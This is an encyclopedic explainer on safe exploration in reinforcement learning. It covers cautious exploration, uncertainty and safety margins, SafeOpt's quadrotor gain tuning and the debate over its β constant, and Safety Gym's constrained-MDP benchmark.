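# Safe exploration and caution under uncertainty in learning agents

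## How learning agents explore, and what it means to do so safely

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without doing serious or permanent damage. It comes up mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, acts, observes the result and adjusts its behaviour. Agents often learn in games and simulators, where a mistake loses them a few points. But reinforcement learning is also used in drones, cooling plants and software agents with access to real computers, where a mistake can cause damage that can't be undone.

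Researchers have tried many ways to make exploration safer, including limiting what the agent may do, estimating how uncertain it is, having a cautious controller take over in an emergency, and letting the agent ask a person for help. These methods share a vocabulary, which a small example can introduce.

### A robot near a staircase

A robot carries parcels from the shelves of a warehouse to a packing desk. The floor is a grid of squares, and along one side an unguarded staircase leads down to the basement. The robot's state is the information that matters for its next decision, in this case the square it stands on and whether it holds a parcel. Its actions are the four moves to a neighbouring square. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens, say 1 for a delivery and a small deduction for every move to discourage unnecessary ones. A policy is the robot's rule for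 picking an action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The robot starts with no map and a more or less arbitrary policy. It moves about, records the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

A robot that only repeated what had worked would keep using the first tolerable route it found. To find a better one, it has to explore, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A simple method, known as epsilon-greedy, picks the best-known action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Suppose that probability is 10%, and a robot at the top of a staircase has four moves to choose from, one of which takes it over the edge. Even if its best-known move is always safe, it has a 2.5% chance of falling on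 each visit. Over 100 visits, the chance that it falls at least once is about 92%.

A cleverer method is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for unfamiliarity. In a simple version that Murphy gives, the bonus is c/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the option and c is a constant. Suppose the robot chooses between two routes and counts 1 for each on-time delivery and 0 for each late one. It has taken the long aisle 100 times and arrived on time 80 times. It has taken a short cut past the stairs 4 times and arrived on time twice. With c = 1, the long aisle scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the short cut scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The robot takes the short cut because it has tried that route less often, which makes the bonus larger.

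Neither recipe accounts for danger, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, points out for epsilon-greedy and for R-max, an optimistic method that gives every poorly known action a bonus as large as the greatest reward available. Under R-max, the robot finds a staircase it has never touched as attractive as anything in the building. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) note that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. Even methods that estimate the risk of disaster can have this flaw. One that they discuss needs repeated crashes or bankruptcies to learn the correct probability of ending in an error state. They conclude that in high-risk settings an agent cannot avoid all such states without knowledge from outside its own experience. For the robot, that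 could be a floor plan or a few hours of watching a human driver.

### When the harm occurs, and whether anyone can undo it

A robot can do harm during training or after deployment, and a method may protect against one and not the other. For example, a robot that learns on a real staircase might never fall once deployed, but only after a thousand machines have been wrecked in training. The same falls in simulation would do no damage. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) separate safety during training from safety after it in a table of more than forty algorithms in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Many of the algorithms have a theoretical safety guarantee only for the final policy, and some of the best known have none. Methods that learn only from existing data are classed as safe during training simply because the agent does not act.

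Mistakes also differ in whether the agent can recover from them. The robot loses a few seconds if it bumps a shelf, but it cannot keep learning if it falls down the stairs. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most exploration methods come with strong efficiency guarantees that implicitly assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. A warehouse with a staircase is not ergodic, nor are most physical systems, so the guarantees do not hold for them.

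Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that the agent be able to return home. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever somebody recalls the robot, some return policy would bring it back to its starting square with probability at least δ. That return policy has to work with what the robot knows, so the existence of a route home is not enough. For example, a one-way door might lead to a back room with two exits, one to home and one to the stairs, which the robot cannot tell apart until it has gone through one. The robot has only an even chance of picking the exit that leads home, so entering the room is unsafe at any level above 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning roughly that nobody knows an efficient method for it. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check, which rules out some safe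 policies. Work on agents that defer to a mentor goes further, with a proof that thorough exploration is itself dangerous.

### Margins, and knowing what the robot does not know

The simplest protection is a safety margin, the distance an agent keeps between what it does and the point at which its designers expect harm. If a robot's wheels can slip by up to 20 centimetres, it should plan paths that stay at least 20 centimetres from the top of a staircase. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a rigorous form of this from control engineering. A planner uses an idealised model of the machine and limits tighter than the real ones, while a second controller keeps the real machine within a bounded distance of the plan. The safety guarantee depends on that bound, so it no longer holds if somebody spills oil and the wheels slip by 40 centimetres.

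How wide the margin should be depends on what the designers are uncertain about. After a thousand passes, the robot's model can predict how often the wheels slip, but not whether they will slip next time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and can't be removed with more data. The robot may also never have driven on the strip of floor behind the stairs, so its model can't predict whether the strip is level. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and one careful visit could resolve it. (García and Fernández call the two kinds inherent and parameter uncertainty.) An agent that confuses them can get stuck. Murphy describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for visiting whatever it predicts badly keeps watching pure noise. A robot built this way might spend its shift watching a flickering lamp. The safe response to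 epistemic uncertainty is to gather information, while aleatoric uncertainty requires leaving room for error.

Designers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of several models for the same task and measuring how much they disagree. On the daily route, five models of the warehouse might all place the edge of the stairs one metre away, but on the unvisited strip their estimates might range from 20 centimetres to two metres, which is a good reason to stop. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because models with the same gap in their data can all make the same mistake.

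Any such estimate is useful for setting limits only if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the robot's model is calibrated, about one in a hundred of the moves it rates 99% likely to be safe will go wrong. If ten in a hundred go wrong, a rule that permits moves at 99% confidence allows ten times as much harm as its designers planned for.

An agent that is well calibrated in one environment may not be in another. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it now meets. For example, a robot might be trained in a building where yellow paint marks the stairs, then moved to one where the stairs are bare grey concrete. The robot may remain just as confident after the move, which is dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which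 do very badly on noisy ones but are often still highly confident. The paper adds that a safety check that relies on a trained model can fail silently in the same way. This is a problem for every method that relies on the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations.

A pessimistic agent subtracts for uncertainty where an optimistic one adds, so the less it knows about an option, the lower it values that option. With the numbers from before, the long aisle now scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the short cut 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the robot stays in the aisle and never finds out whether the short cut was any good. Too much pessimism can have worse effects. García and Fernández cite tests by Gaskett (2003) in a simulated world with a cliff, where a learning rule that values actions by their worst outcome became so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

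Regret is the usual measure of how much reward an agent loses while learning, compared with a stated better policy. If the best policy makes 20 deliveries an hour and the robot makes 12, 16 and 19 in its first three hours, its regret is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 deliveries. Murphy reports that optimism achieves near-optimal regret across many problems of repeated choice. But regret counts only lost reward. If the robot falls down the stairs, its regret grows by 20 deliveries for every hour it is out of service. Injuring someone on the stairs adds nothing to regret unless the designers included injuries in the reward.

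### Three kinds of promise

For this reason safety research usually gives harm a number of its own, the cost, and sets a cost limit, the most of it that is allowed; the formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, on which the Safety Gym benchmark rests. Let the robot incur a cost of 1 for each step it takes inside a half-metre strip along the stairs. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety, which amount to three promises that designers can make about the robot:

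- The average promise: over many shifts, the expected total cost per shift stays at or below the limit.
- The probability promise: harm stays below the limit with at least some stated probability.
- The absolute promise: the robot never takes an unsafe step.

An agent can keep either promise without keeping the other. For example, suppose the average promise allows an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per shift, and the probability promise requires that at least 95% of shifts have none.

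| What the robot does | Average unsafe steps per shift | Shifts with an unsafe step | Average promise | Probability promise | Absolute promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the corner by one step in 1 shift out of 10 | 0.1 | 10% | kept | broken | broken |
| Takes 10 steps along the edge in 1 shift out of 100 | 0.1 | 1% | kept | kept | broken |
| Takes 20 steps along the edge in 1 shift out of 100 | 0.2 | 1% | broken | kept | broken |
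| Always goes the long way round | 0 | 0% | kept | kept | kept |

The robot that cuts the corner meets its limit on average cost, yet it enters the strip about 25 times over a year of 250 shifts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each unit of cost represents. If it is a scuffed floor tile, nobody will mind. If it is a fall, even a limit of 0.01 per shift allows a warehouse with 100 robots, each working one shift a day, to lose one robot a day on average.

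The chance of at least one unsafe step in a run is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the formulations. It connects the first two promises, so the designers could secure the 95% promise by lowering the average limit to 0.05. But that limit would also rule out the robot in the second row, which already met the 95% promise. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) similarly argues that a limit on expected total cost is an indirect and often poor way to control the chance of reaching an unsafe region.

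A probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each time step or to a whole run. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step. If a robot is safe with probability 99.9% at every step and failures are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step shift without one. Guaranteeing 99.9% safety over the whole shift would require each step to be far safer. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests its method on a simulated Mars rover that can be damaged by slopes steeper than 30 degrees. It describes a "probability budget" for failure that shrinks with every step beyond ground known to be safe. Long trips into unknown terrain use up this budget, and the agent becomes conservative.

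An absolute guarantee that the agent will never break a limit makes sense where a single breach does lasting damage. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the example of torque in a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. This guarantee is also the hardest to provide. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that hard limits need accurate models and make the agent somewhat overcautious, and it recommends softer limits for training in simulation and for breaches that the agent can recover from. Most research uses soft constraints, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also notes that they leave the agent free to explore every state, safe or not. Brunke and colleagues stress that even an absolute guarantee holds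 only if its assumptions are true. For example, if the robot's map puts the staircase one square too far east, the robot can obey every rule and still fall.

### Where the problem got its name

Control engineers worked on safe decisions under uncertainty long before reinforcement learning researchers did. They developed adaptive controllers, which retune themselves as they run, and robust controllers, which are designed for every disturbance within a known bound. Operations research contributed risk-sensitive decision processes, which García and Fernández trace to Howard and Matheson in 1972, and constrained ones, which Altman studied in the 1990s. By 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel were referring to a large number of articles on safe exploration. The 2015 survey by García and Fernández defined the field and divided its methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change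 how it explores. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought safe exploration to a wider audience as one of AI's practical safety problems, calling it "arguably the most studied" of them. According to the paper, a hard-coded rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, works well when the designers can list the few things that might go wrong, but probably no one could write such a list for an agent that runs a power grid.

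## A quadrotor tuned by safe trial and error

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. Its controller is software that turns measurements of position and speed into commands, and a few numbers called gains set how strongly it reacts to an error. Engineers usually calculate the first gains from a model of the quadrotor and then adjust them by hand on the real one, where bad gains can make it unstable and cause a crash. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) automated this adjustment on a real quadrotor, using a modified version of SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues had introduced the same year.

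The problem is simpler than the warehouse robot's because each trial involves a single decision. SafeOpt picks a pair of gains, which fixes the drone's policy. The drone then flies a short test, and SafeOpt receives one score.

### The task and the safety threshold

In each five-second test, the drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre along a horizontal line. The controller multiplied the drone's distance from the target by one gain and its speed by another, then added the results to get the angle at which the drone should tilt. A second controller on board, whose workings Berkenkamp and colleagues did not know, turned that angle into motor commands. Without an accurate model of the whole system, they could not calculate the best gains and needed real flights to find them.

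They scored each flight by how far the drone was from its target and how much it moved, tilted and steered, and compared the result with the initial controller's. A pair of gains counted as safe if its score was at or above a fixed threshold. The threshold has to be below the initial controller's score, or SafeOpt could never classify a neighbouring pair as safe.

The score is a proxy for stability. An unstable drone typically scores much worse over a long enough test, so a pair that passes the threshold is probably stable. But any guarantee covers only the score, not hazards it leaves out, such as a person standing in the flight path.

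### Predicting the score of untried gains

Before the drone flies with a pair of gains, SafeOpt has to predict how well they will perform and estimate how wrong that prediction might be. It does both with Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that starts from an assumption about how similar neighbouring scores are. A function k(a, b), called the kernel, expresses this assumption as the covariance between the scores of two settings a and b. Settings close together have a high covariance, so a good flight with one raises the prediction for the other. When settings are far apart, the covariance is near zero and SafeOpt learns almost nothing about one from a flight with the other.

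After some test flights, the predicted score of a new setting a has this mean and variance:

μ(a) = kᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹J

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − kᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹k

J is the list of measured scores, k is the list of covariances between a and each setting already flown, and K is the table of covariances among the flown settings. The measurement noise has variance ν², which the identity matrix I adds to the diagonal of K. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured scores, in which nearby flights generally count for more. The variance starts at k(a, a), the uncertainty before any flight, and shrinks as flights provide information. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, measures epistemic uncertainty, while ν measures aleatoric uncertainty.

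The second formula does not include the measured scores J. As long as the kernel stays fixed, σ depends only on which settings the drone has flown, so surprising scores do not change it. If the kernel is wrong for the drone, σ can be small where the prediction is very inaccurate.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a kernel from the Matérn family, a common choice for moderately smooth functions, with a length scale of 0.05. Under this kernel, the correlation between two scores is 0.95 if one gain differs by 0.01, 0.48 if it differs by 0.05 and 0.14 if it differs by 0.1. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 before any flight, and a single noise-free flight then scores 1. The prediction for a setting 0.01 away is 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.31. For a setting 0.05 away, the prediction is 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.88, only slightly lower than before the flight.

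### Choosing the next flight

SafeOpt turns each prediction into a range from μ(a) − βσ(a) to μ(a) + βσ(a), where β sets how cautious the algorithm is. A setting belongs to the safe set if the lower end of its range is at or above the threshold. The safety margin, βσ(a), is narrow near settings that the drone has flown and wide everywhere else.

With the same drone and the same data, the choice of β can determine whether SafeOpt allows a flight. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a setting has a predicted performance of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 2 the lower bound is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so SafeOpt allows the flight. At β = 4 the lower bound falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so SafeOpt rules it out.

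SafeOpt chooses the next setting to fly from two groups within the safe set. Potential maximisers are settings that could turn out to be the best, because their upper bounds are at least as high as the best lower bound. Potential expanders are settings that could enlarge the safe set. To check whether a setting is an expander, SafeOpt recalculates its predictions as if a flight with that setting had scored its upper bound, then checks whether any setting outside the safe set would qualify. From the two groups combined, it picks the setting with the widest range between its bounds, since that setting's performance is the most uncertain.

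The table shows four settings at β = 2 with a threshold of 0. Setting B is the one from the example above.

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | safe, could be the best |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | safe, could be the best |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | safe, worse than A |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.1 | outside the safe set |

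SafeOpt flies B next, because B's range is 0.8 wide and A's is only 0.4. It would consider C only as an expander, if a good result there could bring D or another setting into the safe set. If the engineers stopped now, SafeOpt would recommend A, which has the highest lower bound. An optimistic algorithm that used only upper bounds would rate D as highly as A.

The original SafeOpt also required a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change as the gains change. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed it because in practice it was one more number for the user to tune. Their version computes the safe set directly from the Gaussian process.

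### Thirty flights without an unsafe setting

For the flight test, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a grid of 10,000 gain pairs, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. They deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to crash the drone. SafeOpt started from a single pair, (−0.4, −0.4), which was stable but performed poorly, and used β = 2.

It ran for 30 flights, and no pair it tried scored below the threshold. The first few flights used gains close to the starting pair. Later flights tried pairs farther away to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones concentrated on the most promising region. With the final gains, the drone reached its new position quickly and smoothly. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a standard optimiser with the same Gaussian process but no safe set would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the uncertainty was greatest, and those gains make the drone unstable.

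The experiment shows that the method can work on real hardware with few trials. It is weaker evidence about how often the method fails. If each flight had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, 30 flights in a row would still all be safe about 21% of the time. For stronger evidence that failures are rare, the engineers would have to rely on the mathematical guarantee.

### The constant that replaced the proof

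SafeOpt's original guarantee is that, with high probability, no trial in the whole run will be unsafe. The proof requires β to be large enough that the true score lies inside the predicted range at every setting and in every round. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proved β with a rule of thumb. The quadrotor experiment used 2, and others used 3 or 4. This invalidates the guarantee, including for the quadrotor's 30 flights.

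With a β of 2, the range contains the score of any one setting with a probability of about 95%, provided that the Gaussian-process model is correct. This is the familiar rule for bell curves, and *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) gives the formula. SafeOpt needs a stronger guarantee, because the range must hold at thousands of settings at once, and for one fixed machine that may not resemble a typical draw from the model.

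Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 randomly generated functions of one variable. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and checked whether the whole function stayed inside the range at β = 2. On average, part of the function fell outside in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, but the number varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt itself, and on one function it broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

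That function was the worst of the 100, and the average across all of them was 3.95% of runs. An engineer with one machine can't tell beforehand whether it resembles the average function or the worst one. The figures come from the original SafeOpt, which uses a Lipschitz constant, and Fiedler and colleagues did not test the version used on the quadrotor. Both versions rely on the same lower bound, so both lose their guarantee when β is too small, but their failure rates could differ.

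### Why nobody knows the right margin

The obvious remedy is to use the proved β. In the form that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, it is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

An engineer can supply or calculate the quantities in the second term: R bounds the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and K is the earlier covariance table. B is harder to supply because it must be at least as large as the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that a given kernel can build.

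An RKHS norm measures how complicated a function is relative to a kernel k. The kernel can be pictured as a bump of fixed shape and width, and the functions in its family as sums of such bumps, some positive and some negative. If the bumps have heights c₁, c₂, … and centres x₁, x₂, …, the function's squared norm is the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. With bumps scaled to a height of 1, a single hill of height 3 has a norm of 3, and adding a distant pit of depth 4 raises the norm to √(9 + 16) = 5. A cliff much steeper than the side of one bump has a high norm because it requires large overlapping bumps that nearly cancel out.

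Such cliffs are common in controllers and tend to lie at the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant at every step. The error slowly dies out if the constant is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001, so a tiny change in the setting can change the score enormously.

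Test flights can't supply B either. The simplest function that fits a set of noise-free measurements never has a higher norm than the true function, so the data give only a lower limit on the norm. The proof needs an upper limit. The measurements could miss a narrow drop in performance between two tested settings, and any extra flights to look for one would have to be known to be safe beforehand.

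With a very large guess for B, SafeOpt may find nothing it is allowed to try if there is little data near the starting point. The second term of the formula is never negative, so a norm of 10 makes β at least 10. The setting with a predicted score of 0.6 would then need a standard deviation of 0.06 or less before SafeOpt allowed it. Fiedler and colleagues add that without a practical way to translate engineering knowledge into a norm, nobody can judge which guess is cautious.

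### Two replacements from the critics

Fiedler and colleagues offer two alternatives. Real-β-SafeOpt is the original algorithm with the proved β, for anyone who knows a valid B. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) brings back the limit on the rate of change and uses only that limit and a noise bound to decide which settings are safe. If a flight scored y, the noise is at most E and the score changes by at most L per unit of gain, then every setting at distance d is safe as long as y − E − L·d is at or above the threshold. For example, if a flight scores 0.6, the noise is at most 0.1, L is 5 and the threshold is 0, then every setting within (0.6 − 0.1)/5 = 0.1 of the flown one is safe.

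If L and E are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty, and its proof takes a few lines. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which of the safe settings to try, so a bad β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. But LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will explore properly, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would get stuck in some cases.

They compared the methods on the same 100 functions, all with a true norm of 10, in 10,000 runs of 20 trials each. Final performance is how far a method got from the safety threshold toward the function's highest value, as a share of the full distance.

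| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

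Even with the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never started, which helps explain why people who build these systems prefer a small constant. Fiedler and colleagues also report that violations returned when they gave Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, so a correct norm does not guarantee safety if the kernel is wrong.

LoSBO did best on every measure, but the test favoured it. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the limit on the rate of change, called the Lipschitz constant, from the test functions and added 10%. An engineer working with a real system can't do that, and Tokmak and colleagues object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reply that it can come from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, and that users have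 to judge case by case whether to trust it. The Lipschitz constant is at least easier to interpret. An engineer may well know that changing a gain by 0.01 can't halve a drone's performance, but hardly anyone could say whether the RKHS norm is below 10. Near a cliff like the one in Tokmak's example, though, a correct limit would be so high that LoSBO could move only in tiny steps.

### The case for the rule of thumb

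Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge reported successes with a constant β on real robots and call it a potentially useful heuristic. Researchers have also applied SafeOpt and related algorithms to deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator.

Caution can come from the kernel as well as from the constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that users can usually choose a conservative kernel, with a short length scale and large variances. This makes σ larger, so even β = 2 gives a wide margin, though tuning then takes more flights. A skilled engineer may therefore get a safe system even though the formula has no proof.

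Fiedler and colleagues answer that these successes came from solving a different problem, because SafeOpt is meant for situations in which even the first failure is unacceptable. If a good β was found through earlier trials, those trials were part of the learning process and had no protection. Picking β from experience produces a cautious optimiser, which may be adequate when a crash only breaks a propeller. A constant β is a sensible choice for a cheap drone in a laboratory with a net, but a medical device needs a margin that someone can defend before the first trial.

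### Accepting a fixed rate of failures

Zhang and colleagues avoid needing to know the norm by allowing some violations. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, lets the user choose a tolerable share of unsafe trials and adjusts β during the run to stay within it. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that correct a model's uncertainty estimates by checking how often the model has been wrong.

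The algorithm keeps a tally that rises after each unsafe trial and falls a little after each safe one. β increases with the tally, from about 0.67 at a tally of 0.5 to about 1.96 at 0.95. At a tally of 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may use only the settings that the user declared safe at the start. Those settings cause no violations, so the tally falls again and exploration can resume.

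Zhang and colleagues prove that when feedback on safety is noise-free, the share of unsafe trials at the end of the run is at most the chosen rate, whatever the function. Their version for noisy feedback meets the same limit with a chosen probability. Neither version needs an RKHS norm or a Lipschitz constant.

But the method learns how cautious to be from its failures, so it suits problems where failures are survivable. A limit of 10% over 30 flights permits three unsafe ones, and the first might destroy the drone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests candidate drugs and wants few of them to cause side effects. The company can continue its search after a bad result, although whether a given rate of side effects is acceptable depends on how severe they are.

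### Attempts to estimate the norm

Tokmak and colleagues tried to estimate the missing number, B, from data. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as its estimate. With more trials, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate tightens. The algorithm also works with small regions around the tested settings, where the norm may be lower than across the whole range.

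The estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial test functions. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two numbers in the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright. The controller improved considerably over 30 trials, all safe. In simulated control tasks, by contrast, ordinary SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when the guess for the norm was low, and in one task this made a lunar lander crash. With a high guess, it mostly explored very little or stopped early.

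The proof by Tokmak and colleagues assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. The proof therefore replaces an untestable guess about one number with an assumption about a distribution, which can't be tested either. With the parameters they chose for their experiments, the proof guaranteed an entirely safe run with a probability of only about 89%.

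In May 2026, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler published *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. They measure a function on finer and finer grids and fit a curve to the norms of the simplest functions through the points. The curve levels off, and its limit is an estimate of the true norm. In 14 of 16 tests with known norms, their method for estimating an upper bound gave a value slightly above the true norm, such as 21.29 for a norm of 21.19. In one of the other two tests it matched the true norm to five decimal places, and in the other it fell just short, with 4.49873 against 4.49880.

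This works for a function that a computer can evaluate safely and without noise, such as an existing controller that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. Tuning the quadrotor's gains was also a two-variable problem, but SafeOpt had 30 noisy flights, each of which could have ended in a crash. Wenzel and colleagues state that no general solution exists yet, and leave noisy or restricted measurements to future work.

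The same assumption appears in research on agents that act over many steps, the setting in which SOOPER explores with a cautious policy to fall back on. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still requires a known bound on the RKHS norm, now of the function that describes how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions.

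## Safety Gym: a limit on average harm

The engineers who tuned the quadrotor wanted every test flight to be safe, but much of the research on learning agents accepts some harm and limits the average instead. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a collection of simulated robot tasks for comparing such methods.

Safety Gym comes with three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls per leg. The robot has to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box while avoiding fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, moving objects called gremlins, and circles on the floor that mark dangerous ground. The layout changes with every attempt, or episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

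*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the tasks and the first results. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the robot does anything unsafe during it, and it counts only once however many things the robot touches. The experiments set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

### The constrained Markov decision process

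An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. The agent then has to solve this problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under the policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected total cost. Designers can give each kind of harm its own cost and limit.

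The best policy may have to act partly at random. Suppose a robot can take a fast route that earns 20 and costs 65, or a careful one that earns 8 and costs 15. Only the careful route meets a limit of 25, and it leaves 10 units unused. If the robot picks the fast route at random in one episode out of five, its expected cost is 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 15 = 25 and its expected reward is 10.4. It now meets the limit exactly, although about every fifth episode costs 65. (Designers who care about those bad episodes can limit the tail of the cost distribution instead.)

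Kushwaha and colleagues explain that linear programming finds the best policy exactly when a problem is small and its probabilities are known. A robot with continuous sensor readings and no model of its surroundings has to find a policy by trial and error.

### Why not a fixed penalty?

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a limit, the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

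The right penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost outside a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned reward but accumulated a massive cost, and with a penalty of 5 it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward.

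Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn a cost function from human judgements, just as it can learn a reward. They also conjecture that costs carry over between jobs better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Their experiments do not test this conjecture.

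### Counting the harm done during training

Testing only the finished policy misses any harm the agent did during training. Ray and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The rate includes unsafe steps within the limit because they carry as much risk as those above it. If the average training episode met the limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, the cost rate is at most 0.025.

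"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the cost rate doesn't capture variation between episodes. A run whose cost swings between 0 and 50 per episode has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, though the steady run is clearly preferable.

Even a good cost rate can mean too many unsafe steps for training a physical robot, if each one breaks something like a vase. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run with a cost rate of 0.025 would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so the same rate would mean 2.5 million.

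Not all researchers have adopted the proposal. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy.

### A price on unsafe steps

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price that changes during training. It works with this objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the price of one unit of cost, and it can't be negative. Training repeats three steps:

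1. The agent runs for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm measures the average reward and cost.
2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. It changes the price to max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α is a step size.

Suppose the measured harm is 45, the limit is 25 and the step size is 0.05. The penalty for each unsafe step then rises by 0.05 × (45 − 25) = 1, say from 0.5 to 1.5. Under the old penalty, a shortcut that earned an extra 4 and took 3 unsafe steps was worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 to the agent. It is now worth 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the agent gradually learns to avoid it. If the next batch has an average harm of 15, the penalty falls by 0.5.

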